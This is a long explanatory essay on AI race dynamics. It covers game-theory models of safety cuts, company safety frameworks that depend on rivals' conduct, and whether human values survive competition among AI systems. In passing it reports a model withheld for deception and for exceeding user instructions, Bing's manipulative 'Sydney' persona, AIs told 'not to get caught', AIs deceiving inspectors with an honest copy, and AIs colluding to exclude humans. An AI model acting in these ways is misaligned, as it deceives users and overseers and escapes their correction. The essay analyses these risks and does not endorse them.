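| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
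| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more information all make a disaster more likely here. Enmity always raises the risk, but the other two results have exceptions. If capability mattered much more (*µ* = 5) and teams with an enmity of 0.5 knew only their own capability, the risk would be 3% with two teams and about 1% with five. Only weak teams would skimp on safety, and a weak team would seldom win against four others. If capability mattered much less (*µ* = 0.5), two teams with the same enmity would cause a disaster 78% of the time if each knew only its own capability, but 67% of the time if both knew both capabilities. The risk would still be lowest, at 50%, if neither team knew either capability.

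The claim that information is dangerous therefore depends on what teams already know. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players' unsafe choices depended on their position in the race and on how their opponent behaved, which suggests another way that information could matter. However, the researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and an unsafe choice put only the player who made it at risk.

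Sharing the prize would lower enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the 2013 model to study promises by AI firms to share extreme profits. If five teams race under full information and the winner must give each loser half as much as it keeps, the winner keeps a third of the prize and each loser gets a sixth, equivalent to an enmity of 0.5. The chance of disaster falls from 67% to 45%, and each team's expected earnings rise from 6.6% of the prize to 11%. Every team should therefore want the promise before it knows who is ahead, though a team with a long lead may refuse to sign.

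The model leaves out time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would also leave less time for research on controlling AI and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research. On the other hand, real companies release one AI model after another, so they can learn from a failure that isn't catastrophic and respond to how a rival behaved last time.

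### When rules help

Rules can do harm if they slow down a race that wasn't dangerous. Han and colleagues studied this in *To regulate or not* (2019), using an evolutionary model in which teams must complete a fixed number of steps to win. Safe teams spend resources on precautions, while unsafe teams skip them and move faster but risk a setback.

Suppose that unsafe teams move twice as fast but have a probability *r* of losing everything, that tied teams split the prize, and that precautions cost very little relative to the prize. Two safe teams get half a prize each. Two unsafe teams also get half each, but in half the time, so each earns an average of 1 − *r* over the same period. An unsafe team that races a safe one earns 2(1 − *r*) on average, and the safe team gets nothing. If *r* is below 50%, two unsafe teams do better than two safe ones. But when half of all teams are safe, unsafe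 teams earn 1.5(1 − *r*) on average and safe teams earn 0.25. If teams copy those that earn more, unsafe methods spread unless *r* is above about 83%. Between 50% and 83%, teams would earn more if they were all safe, but copying the higher earners makes them unsafe.

*Evolutionary game theory* (2023) describes the same three regions and concludes that only the middle one needs regulation. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), penalizing all unsafe teams makes the middle region safer but suppresses useful innovation where the risk is low. Penalizing only the unsafe teams that had volunteered to be safe avoids this problem.

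In the baseline model, a setback harms only the team that took the risk. If an AI disaster harmed everyone, speed would stop being worthwhile at a risk much lower than 50%, and rules would be needed under a wider range of conditions.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they plan to take. Anthropic's first framework, published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

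Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The July version (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

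The policy now includes three promises that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **It clearly leads in highly capable models** | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| **All its close competitors have strong safety measures** | To match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
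| **A competitor has a better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost** | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first promise follows the 2013 model, where a leader can be as cautious as its lead allows. The second resembles the fish farmers' contract that takes effect only if everyone signs. If every company made this promise and could check on the others, mutual caution could be an equilibrium. But Anthropic requires strong evidence about all its close competitors, so one careless or secretive company would release it from the promise. In that case, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause, but it doesn't promise one.

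OpenAI had added a similar clause ten months earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable protections, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI would first have to confirm what the rival had done and judge that adjusting its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared.

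The last condition prevents OpenAI from matching the rival's standard, but lets it move most of the way there. Whether that adds much risk depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants help making a weapon can use whichever model has the weakest protections, so OpenAI's stricter protections may achieve little once a rival has released an equally capable model. In that case, the replacement excuse may be largely true. It fails for a model that might cause a disaster by acting against its developers' intentions, because a second dangerous model adds to the risk from the first. If each has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 19%.

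The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, though he credited it for saying so openly instead of quietly breaking them later. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, pausing while less careful rivals continued, had not yet arisen. It weakened the promise in anticipation of a race, before keeping the promise had put it behind.

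### People who leave

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture broken; OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026).

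In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, then urged others to follow. Their departure could deprive the companies of valuable staff and embarrass them into changing. But it could also weaken safety norms by the same process that removed the artists from Alexander's island of rats. If the most cautious people leave, the average employee becomes less cautious even though nobody has changed their mind, and fewer employees would object to a rushed release.

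### Standards that spread, and a release that didn't happen

Companies have copied each other's precautions too. OpenAI says in its 2025 framework that its reports on models' capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that a framework from Meta helped inform its criteria for which risks to track. GovAI says company frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

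SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Companies can be penalized for breaking their own commitments, which is close to the penalty that worked best in Han and colleagues' model. Enforcement makes these commitments more credible, but because companies still write most of them, it also gives them a reason to promise less.

OpenAI's strongest evidence of restraint is its decision, confirmed on 28 September 2026, not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back for instructions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

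OpenAI accepted the delay even though no rival had agreed to hold back a model in return. The delay probably did OpenAI little commercial harm, though. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two related models the week before, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. Customers also dislike a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix these faults. Holding back a model that customers loved but the safety team feared would have been a harder test.

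### Would a slowdown be an illegal agreement?

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. They wrote that competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

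On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for a slowdown. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours all four of the biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. These endorsements were easy to make and, like any promise in a social dilemma, are weak evidence of what a company intends to do.

One of the more expensive proposals is to give outside evaluators offices, badges and access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has committed to this, according to Huamani and Chan (2026) in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could expose careless work, which would help companies keep promises that depend on their rivals keeping theirs. If the 2013 model is right, however, evaluators should be careful about telling each company how capable its rivals' AI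 systems are. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a research group, cautioned that such audits remain voluntary and under company control until the commitments are firm and public.

Amodei ranked possible international agreements from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, tests before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a general slowdown or pause. He argued that a speed limit would give up little strategic advantage and compared it to Cold War limits on missiles. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thought the necessary coordination between countries was "highly unrealistic".

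Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that consumers get less for their money when rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

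The plaintiffs' case raises a real difficulty, because three companies on Alexander's lake that agree to run filters may also agree to raise the price of fish. An outsider may then struggle to tell which agreement made fish more expensive. But the plaintiffs want each company to decide for itself, which the petition's signatories said competition rules out.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. Both could be right, because a company can test its models and admit evaluators without anyone's agreement, but it can't limit how fast its rivals move.

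Others distrust even a narrow waiver. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies in one country would be writing the rules for everyone. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could identify which conversations are lawful without protecting an agreement on prices. But it probably wouldn't stop private customers from suing, which is how this case began.

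A law that set the same limits for every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies wouldn't need to agree on limits among themselves. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and his administration wants American companies to stay ahead of China. A national law also wouldn't bind developers in China unless it applied to everything sold in the United States and they wanted to sell there. California's rules on car exhaust work this way, applying to cars sold in the state wherever they are made.

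### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how Anthropic would behave without OpenAI as a competitor, whereas economists in Zurich could run the same experiment with and without bargaining. The companies' own explanations help a little. Brandeis had to infer why American states dropped their limits on corporations, but Anthropic wrote that a collective action problem led it to change its policy. Yet a company that wants more freedom has an obvious reason to blame its competitors. Anthropic also made part of the change because it had come to think that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid.

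Promises and behaviour can also move in opposite directions. OpenAI held back a model while its framework allowed it to loosen its safeguards in response to a rival. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, but that doesn't show it would have paused before or wouldn't now. The published frameworks are good evidence that companies have become less willing to make commitments that hold whatever their rivals do, but much weaker evidence that competition has made the models more dangerous.

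One test for a race among American states was whether they followed rivals' lenient choices more readily than strict ones. That test is hard to apply to AI companies. OpenAI adopted reports like Anthropic's, and Anthropic later made some of its commitments depend on what rivals do, as OpenAI had done. With so few companies and changes, even a one-sided pattern would not be convincing yet.

Outside evaluators could collect better evidence by recording how long each company tests its models and how often managers overrule the safety staff. If competition is eroding standards, companies should test for less time when a rival is close to a release and for longer when they are well ahead. If a company's testing were equally brief in both situations, the cause would be something other than competition, and slowing its rivals down wouldn't make it test for longer.

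## Could human values survive long competition among AI systems?

Companies that race to build AI may also rely on it to make their own decisions. If AI systems come to run most firms and armies, they will compete on behalf of their owners, or perhaps for themselves, and that competition could last far longer than the present race between a few companies. Some researchers expect it to eliminate whatever doesn't help to win, as Alexander fears. Others answer that competition gave people their values.

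### How the worry developed

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. Humour, love, games and art may not help such a mind earn a living, so minds that only worked would multiply faster. A mind might also become more efficient by replacing parts of itself with standard software, until nothing in it was conscious. Even if everyone made these choices freely and technology kept advancing, everything that made the progress worthwhile could disappear. Bostrom thought preventing this would require a "singleton", a world order with only one independent decision-maker at the top.

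In a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, called the loss of human values to competition "value erosion". He pointed out that the pressure on AI developers to skimp on safety is equally a pressure to sacrifice any other human value that gets in the way of winning, even if no mind can copy itself. He suggested that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy and relative equality.

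A reader objected that customers often pay extra for safety, as they do with baby products, and that when they don't pay for it, they may not want it. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option, only 2% of buyers took them. The reader thought competition reduces safety too far only when the harm falls on someone outside the deal. Dafoe replied that every race does some harm of this kind, because whatever raises one competitor's chance of winning lowers the others'.

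He measures competitive pressure by how much a little more effort changes the chance of winning. Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100. One spends *x*, the other spends *y*, and the first wins with probability *x*^*r*/(*x*^*r* + *y*^*r*), where *r* measures how much spending matters. In equilibrium each firm spends 25*r*. If the contest is a lottery (*r* = 0), neither spends anything. If *r* is 2, each spends 50, which is all it can expect to win. Each firm wins half the time in either case, so the spending gains them nothing and leaves them less money for anything else they value.

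In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Dafoe said that technology only opens a door and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". A group can ignore a useful technology until another group adopts it and begins to win. He gave the agricultural revolution as an example, which probably made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that selection would act on the AI systems themselves. Selection requires only that systems differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, plus some illegal things that are occasionally more profitable. Its owner grows faster, and other companies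 copy the instruction. Hendrycks calls the resulting behaviour selfish, meaning that it helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system has selfish intentions.

Hendrycks also expects AI to evolve much faster than animals. Suppose a trait starts in one system in a thousand and gives it a 1% advantage per generation. The trait reaches half the population after ln 999 / ln 1.01 ≈ 694 generations. That would take about 17,000 years in people, but about 13 years in AI systems if a generation lasted a week. Hendrycks imagines systems that change their own code hundreds of times an hour. Selection could hardly work at that speed, because it takes time to find out which version earns more in the market.

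Selection also favours honest systems if dishonesty is expensive. A company whose AI breaks the law may face ruinous fines, and in the experiment with arithmetic agents, selection made the agents more accurate when errors incurred fines. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on whether people remain willing and able to impose such penalties.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose that ability without any AI trying to seize power. People influence governments by voting and economies by choosing what to buy. But governments and economies also serve people because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Suppose neglecting schools and hospitals would lower wages by 10%. A government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages would lose 8% of its total revenue. If AI did most of the work and taxes on wages provided only 5% of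 revenue, the government would lose 0.5%.

Their argument about culture is similar. A custom that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with their society, which limited how harmful customs could become. An ideology that AI systems passed to one another would not need healthy human followers to survive. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes acted as a volatile, manipulative character called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing entered later training data, and people found that a few lines of text could make other companies' models behave the same way. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because language models reproduce it so easily.

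*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption that AI will improve without interruption while people steadily lose influence. AI has continued to improve quickly, so the second part of the assumption is weaker. People might not give up their influence without resisting, since they still have votes, property and jobs that others need done. Kulveit and colleagues reply that firms that gain from replacing people would spend some of their new wealth on changing laws and public opinion.

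Governments may not all respond to competition in the same way. At a workshop in July 2025, Morgan MacInnes presented joint work with Dafoe arguing that technological competition can push states to protect their own citizens less, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. Liam Patell responded with a model in which citizens' welfare can survive under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete.

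### Rivals with nothing to regret

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spoke at the same workshop and gave a longer version of his talk, *Can goodness compete?*, in San Francisco that month. He assumes that human workers will eventually be unable to compete with AI. Human values might still do well, because AI systems could do all the work in pursuit of what people care about, just as a parent's values direct the work of a guard she hires to protect her children. Carlsmith also supposes that people have learned to build AI that reliably pursues whatever goal they choose, and he asks whether good goals would still lose.

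Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay doesn't adequately separate two ways this could happen. One is a social dilemma such as an arms race, which both sides have a reason to end by agreement. Reaching and enforcing the agreement may be hard, but he is optimistic that better technology will help.

The harder problem arises if the strategy-stealing assumption is false. This assumption, which Carlsmith takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that agents with good values can copy any rival's strategy and so have no inherent disadvantage. For example, someone who wants as much happiness as possible and an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible both first need energy, money and computers. The person can copy whatever the AI does to get them, and the two differ only in what they finally make. If people with good values start with 99% of the world's resources and are as good as their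 rivals at acquiring more, they should end up with about 99%.

Carlsmith's main counterexample is the "locust", a rival that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Suppose two civilisations race to settle ten galaxies, and either can travel faster by burning 40% of every galaxy it reaches. If only one burns, it reaches all ten first; otherwise they get five each. The table shows how many galaxies' worth of resources a civilisation has left for whatever it wants to make.

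| | Rival holds back | Rival burns |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 5 | 0 |
| **It burns** | 6 | 3 |

This is a social dilemma, and two civilisations that want to make something would both welcome an enforceable treaty that gave them 5 each instead of 3. Locusts wouldn't welcome it, because they care only about how many galaxies they reach and how soon, and the treaty would give them the same five galaxies later. A rival facing locusts can burn too and keep 3, or hold back and get nothing.

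Carlsmith concludes that coordination doesn't solve this problem. In the example, though, the locusts might accept a border. If their rival let them have six galaxies without a race, they would get one more than they would by racing, and the rival would keep four intact galaxies instead of the equivalent of three. But the rival would have to be able to defend the border, and the locusts would get more than half of everything in each such deal.

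Much therefore depends on whether defence is easier than attack. One reader of the talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space. On that estimate, ignoring locusts altogether would lose roughly 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised that people are so confident about wars between galaxies.

He lists several other ways in which good values could put an agent at a disadvantage.

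| What a good agent may insist on | What a rival may do |
|---|---|
| **Not lying, cheating or stealing** | Whatever works |
| **Avoiding strategies that cause suffering or require tyranny** | Use them if they win |
| **Protecting frail human bodies** | Have nothing so fragile to protect |
| **Making sure its successors share its values** | Save the expense |
| **Values that are hard to convey** | Spread ones that persuade more easily |
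| **Reflecting before it acts** | Act at once, even if it would regret this on reflection |

These disadvantages don't all favour bad agents. A bad agent may have scruples or fragile dependants of its own, and an agent known to keep its word may find partners more easily. Carlsmith admits that it is slightly unfair to pick the worst possible opponent from all conceivable value systems, since real competition might never produce one. But he worries about gradual movement towards one. An agent that starts to want money or power for its own sake may gain a small advantage, and selection can then build on that advantage even if such an opponent never fully emerges.

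A world of locusts might still have some value. The locusts would need to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and outwit each other, and if any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, they would be conscious. Carlsmith is less hopeful that their world would include pleasure, beauty or kindness to the weak.

### The danger in restraining competition

If some values win unfairly, the obvious remedy is to stop anyone from creating agents with those values, or to limit the agents' growth. Carlsmith mentions limits on reproduction, military power, technology and the settlement of space. He finds these frightening because whoever enforced them would need enormous power and foresight. People might support central control imagining it will be wise, and get a tyranny or an incompetent monopoly that stops all experiment and growth. Hanson's fear of a single world culture with no rivals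 to correct it would fully apply to such control.

The restraint might also fail. Competition could continue among the departments and subsystems of the ruling power, and a civilisation that had limited its own strength could meet another that hadn't. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would require restraining locust-like values a good deal. An audience member said this sounded like what liberal democracies already do to capitalism, and he agreed that his view was not a radical departure.

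### Competition as the source of kindness

In December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge gave a more hopeful answer in a talk at the next workshop in the series. He argued that something must be wrong with the theory that fierce competition always destroys everything but the drive to reproduce. Humans, like every other species, evolved through fierce competition for scarce resources, yet they love their friends.

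Millidge argues that a group that works together can defeat individuals who fight each other, so evolution favoured the feelings that hold groups together. Affection makes people help one another, and anger makes them punish cheats. Societies then turned these feelings into ideals such as justice and honour, and into systems such as liberalism, which let people with different beliefs work together. He expects societies of AI systems to reinvent many of these, much as cooperation has evolved independently in many animals. Cultural group selection is one version of this argument, applied to human norms.

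Like Hanson, he distrusts slack, because most of the ways a creature with spare resources could drift are bad for it, and few lead to anything people would admire.

Competition need not make everyone the same either. Huge numbers of plankton species coexist, even though they compete intensely in fairly uniform water. One reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a strategy does worse as it becomes more common, because others adapt to exploit or resist it. This gives rare strategies an advantage, which helps preserve variety.

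Biologists' hawk–dove game shows how this could protect peaceful agents. Suppose pairs of agents meet over a resource worth 4, and the loser of a fight loses 10. Two aggressive agents fight and average (4 − 10)/2 = −3 each. Two peaceful agents share the resource and get 2 each. When an aggressive agent meets a peaceful one, the aggressive agent gets 4 and the peaceful one gets nothing. If a share *p* of the population is aggressive, aggressive agents average 4(1 − *p*) − 3*p* and peaceful ones average 2(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 0.4, so 60% of the population remains peaceful even though peaceful agents lose every dispute with aggressive ones.

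This protection depends on fights causing heavy losses. An AI that could restore itself from a backup might lose only 5 in a defeat, and the aggressive share would rise to 80%. If it lost 4 or less, peaceful agents would die out. Frequency-dependent selection can also preserve variety without preserving anything people value.

### Would AI systems meet the conditions?

Millidge thinks cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions, and he doubts that AI systems will meet all of them. One condition is that many agents have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any of them. Suppose one AI has 30% of all power and seven others have 10% each. At first, any four of the others can defeat it together. But if it grows by 15% a year and they grow by 5%, it will match all seven combined in a little over nine years, so a coalition may have to act early.

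AI could also remove an old limit on how large a single power can grow. One reason a pharaoh could not conquer the world was that he had to rely on generals who might prefer to be pharaoh themselves, but an AI could send a copy of itself instead. Millidge suggests that AI systems might merge into enormous minds, as single cells once combined into animals, and he accepts that this could end in a singleton. The speed of light would still impose a limit, because a message to even the nearest star takes years. A mind there would have to act alone and might come to want different things.

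Agents must also have something to gain from one another. People want many things, so they can easily find trades. An AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staplers would each want all the metal. A commenter on the talk's transcript noted that the two could still merge into one AI that pursued both goals in proportion to their bargaining power, which might be better for both than fighting.

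Reputation should work better among AI systems than among people, who forget old wrongs. An AI could remember every past dealing, and it might expect to deal with the same partners for centuries, which would make cheating less attractive. But a reputation is useful only if it stays with the agent that earned it. The owner of a cheating AI could relaunch it under a new name, or buy a trusted AI and change its instructions.

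Millidge expects AI systems to communicate far better than people by passing their internal representations directly to each other. But better communication solves coordination problems more readily than social dilemmas, because AI systems could still make false promises. It could also leave out humans, who would have to take part through slow conversation.

Cheats must also be detectable. AI systems might read each other's code and thoughts so thoroughly that deception became impossible. Millidge points out that many human values exist to deter cheating and might disappear if nobody could cheat, though he thinks this could be a good thing. Inspection may be less reliable than he hopes, because an AI could show an honest copy and send a different one to do the work.

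The remaining condition is that agents can't calculate everything. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because working out when stealing is safe would be exhausting and often impossible for them. An AI with enough computing power could work it out each time. Millidge accepts that such systems might build something that looked like a civilisation without having values as moral philosophers understand them.

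### Cooperation without friendship

The same commenter thinks this last condition would fail long before AI became superhuman, because even ordinary people drop habits as soon as they stop being useful. For example, someone who puts on high heels immediately changes how she walks. An agent that helps others only because doing so usually benefits it can stop when it no longer benefits. The commenter thinks that real friendship means caring about someone for their own sake, and that competition gives a capable strategist no reason to care in that way.

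A selfish agent and a friend can behave identically for years. The selfish agent has reason to keep helping a useful partner as long as they are likely enough to meet again. If it learns that the partner will probably shut down soon, it stops helping, while a friend might help even more.

Weakness is also dangerous under Nowak's rule for direct reciprocity, because a selfish agent has no reason to help someone who can return less than the agent gives up, however long the relationship is likely to last. If the agent gives up 1 unit to help and the partner's help is worth only half a unit, the chance of another encounter would have to be greater than 1/0.5 = 2, which is impossible. People could be in this position if AI does everything more cheaply than they can. AI systems might still hire them for a few tasks, but would also compete with them for land and energy, and Kulveit and colleagues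 warn that people might be unable to afford necessities.

Human history gives some reason to worry. Another commenter accepted that competition had produced goodness among people of similar power, but pointed to how people have treated other animals. Many people care about animals that can do nothing for them, so kindness can extend beyond its original purpose. But this kindness hasn't stopped people from treating animals very badly when that was profitable.

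AI systems could also cooperate with one another and leave people out. One commenter compared them to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements. The commenter finds that useful but doesn't care about corporations for their own sake, and thinks a world containing nothing else would be dead. Millidge conceded much of this in reply. He thinks competition may often lead to cooperation, but "this cooperation doesn't have to involve humans", and it might not produce values that people would consider good.

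His own suggestions are tentative. Developers should align as many AI systems as possible, so that a large coalition has reason to resist the few that go wrong. Different developers may choose different values, as long as these overlap enough for the systems to treat people decently. He also hopes that brain-computer interfaces will let humans join in. Language models at least start with detailed knowledge of human morality, which was not available to evolution. But they could know what people value without valuing it themselves, and they would also have to retain those values under selection pressure.

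### What each side would have to show

Those who expect values to erode need to show that ruthless agents would keep an advantage after other agents adapt, form coalitions and impose penalties, not just that such agents could exist. Hendrycks would need to show that AI agents with weaker moral constraints earn more over several years in markets where buyers and courts can respond. Carlsmith would need to show that agents with locust-like goals are likely to arise and that nobody could contain them by defending a border. Kulveit and colleagues would need evidence that governments treat citizens worse as governments depend on them less, even where citizens can still vote.

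Millidge's side would have to show that cooperation among AI systems extends to those who have nothing to offer. Agents that helped only while they benefited would not protect people who had lost their economic value. Researchers could test this by letting agents cooperate with a partner for a long time and then making the partner useless. If the agents continued to help, and if those that helped were not outcompeted by the rest over many generations, this would be some evidence that kindness can persist after it stops being useful.
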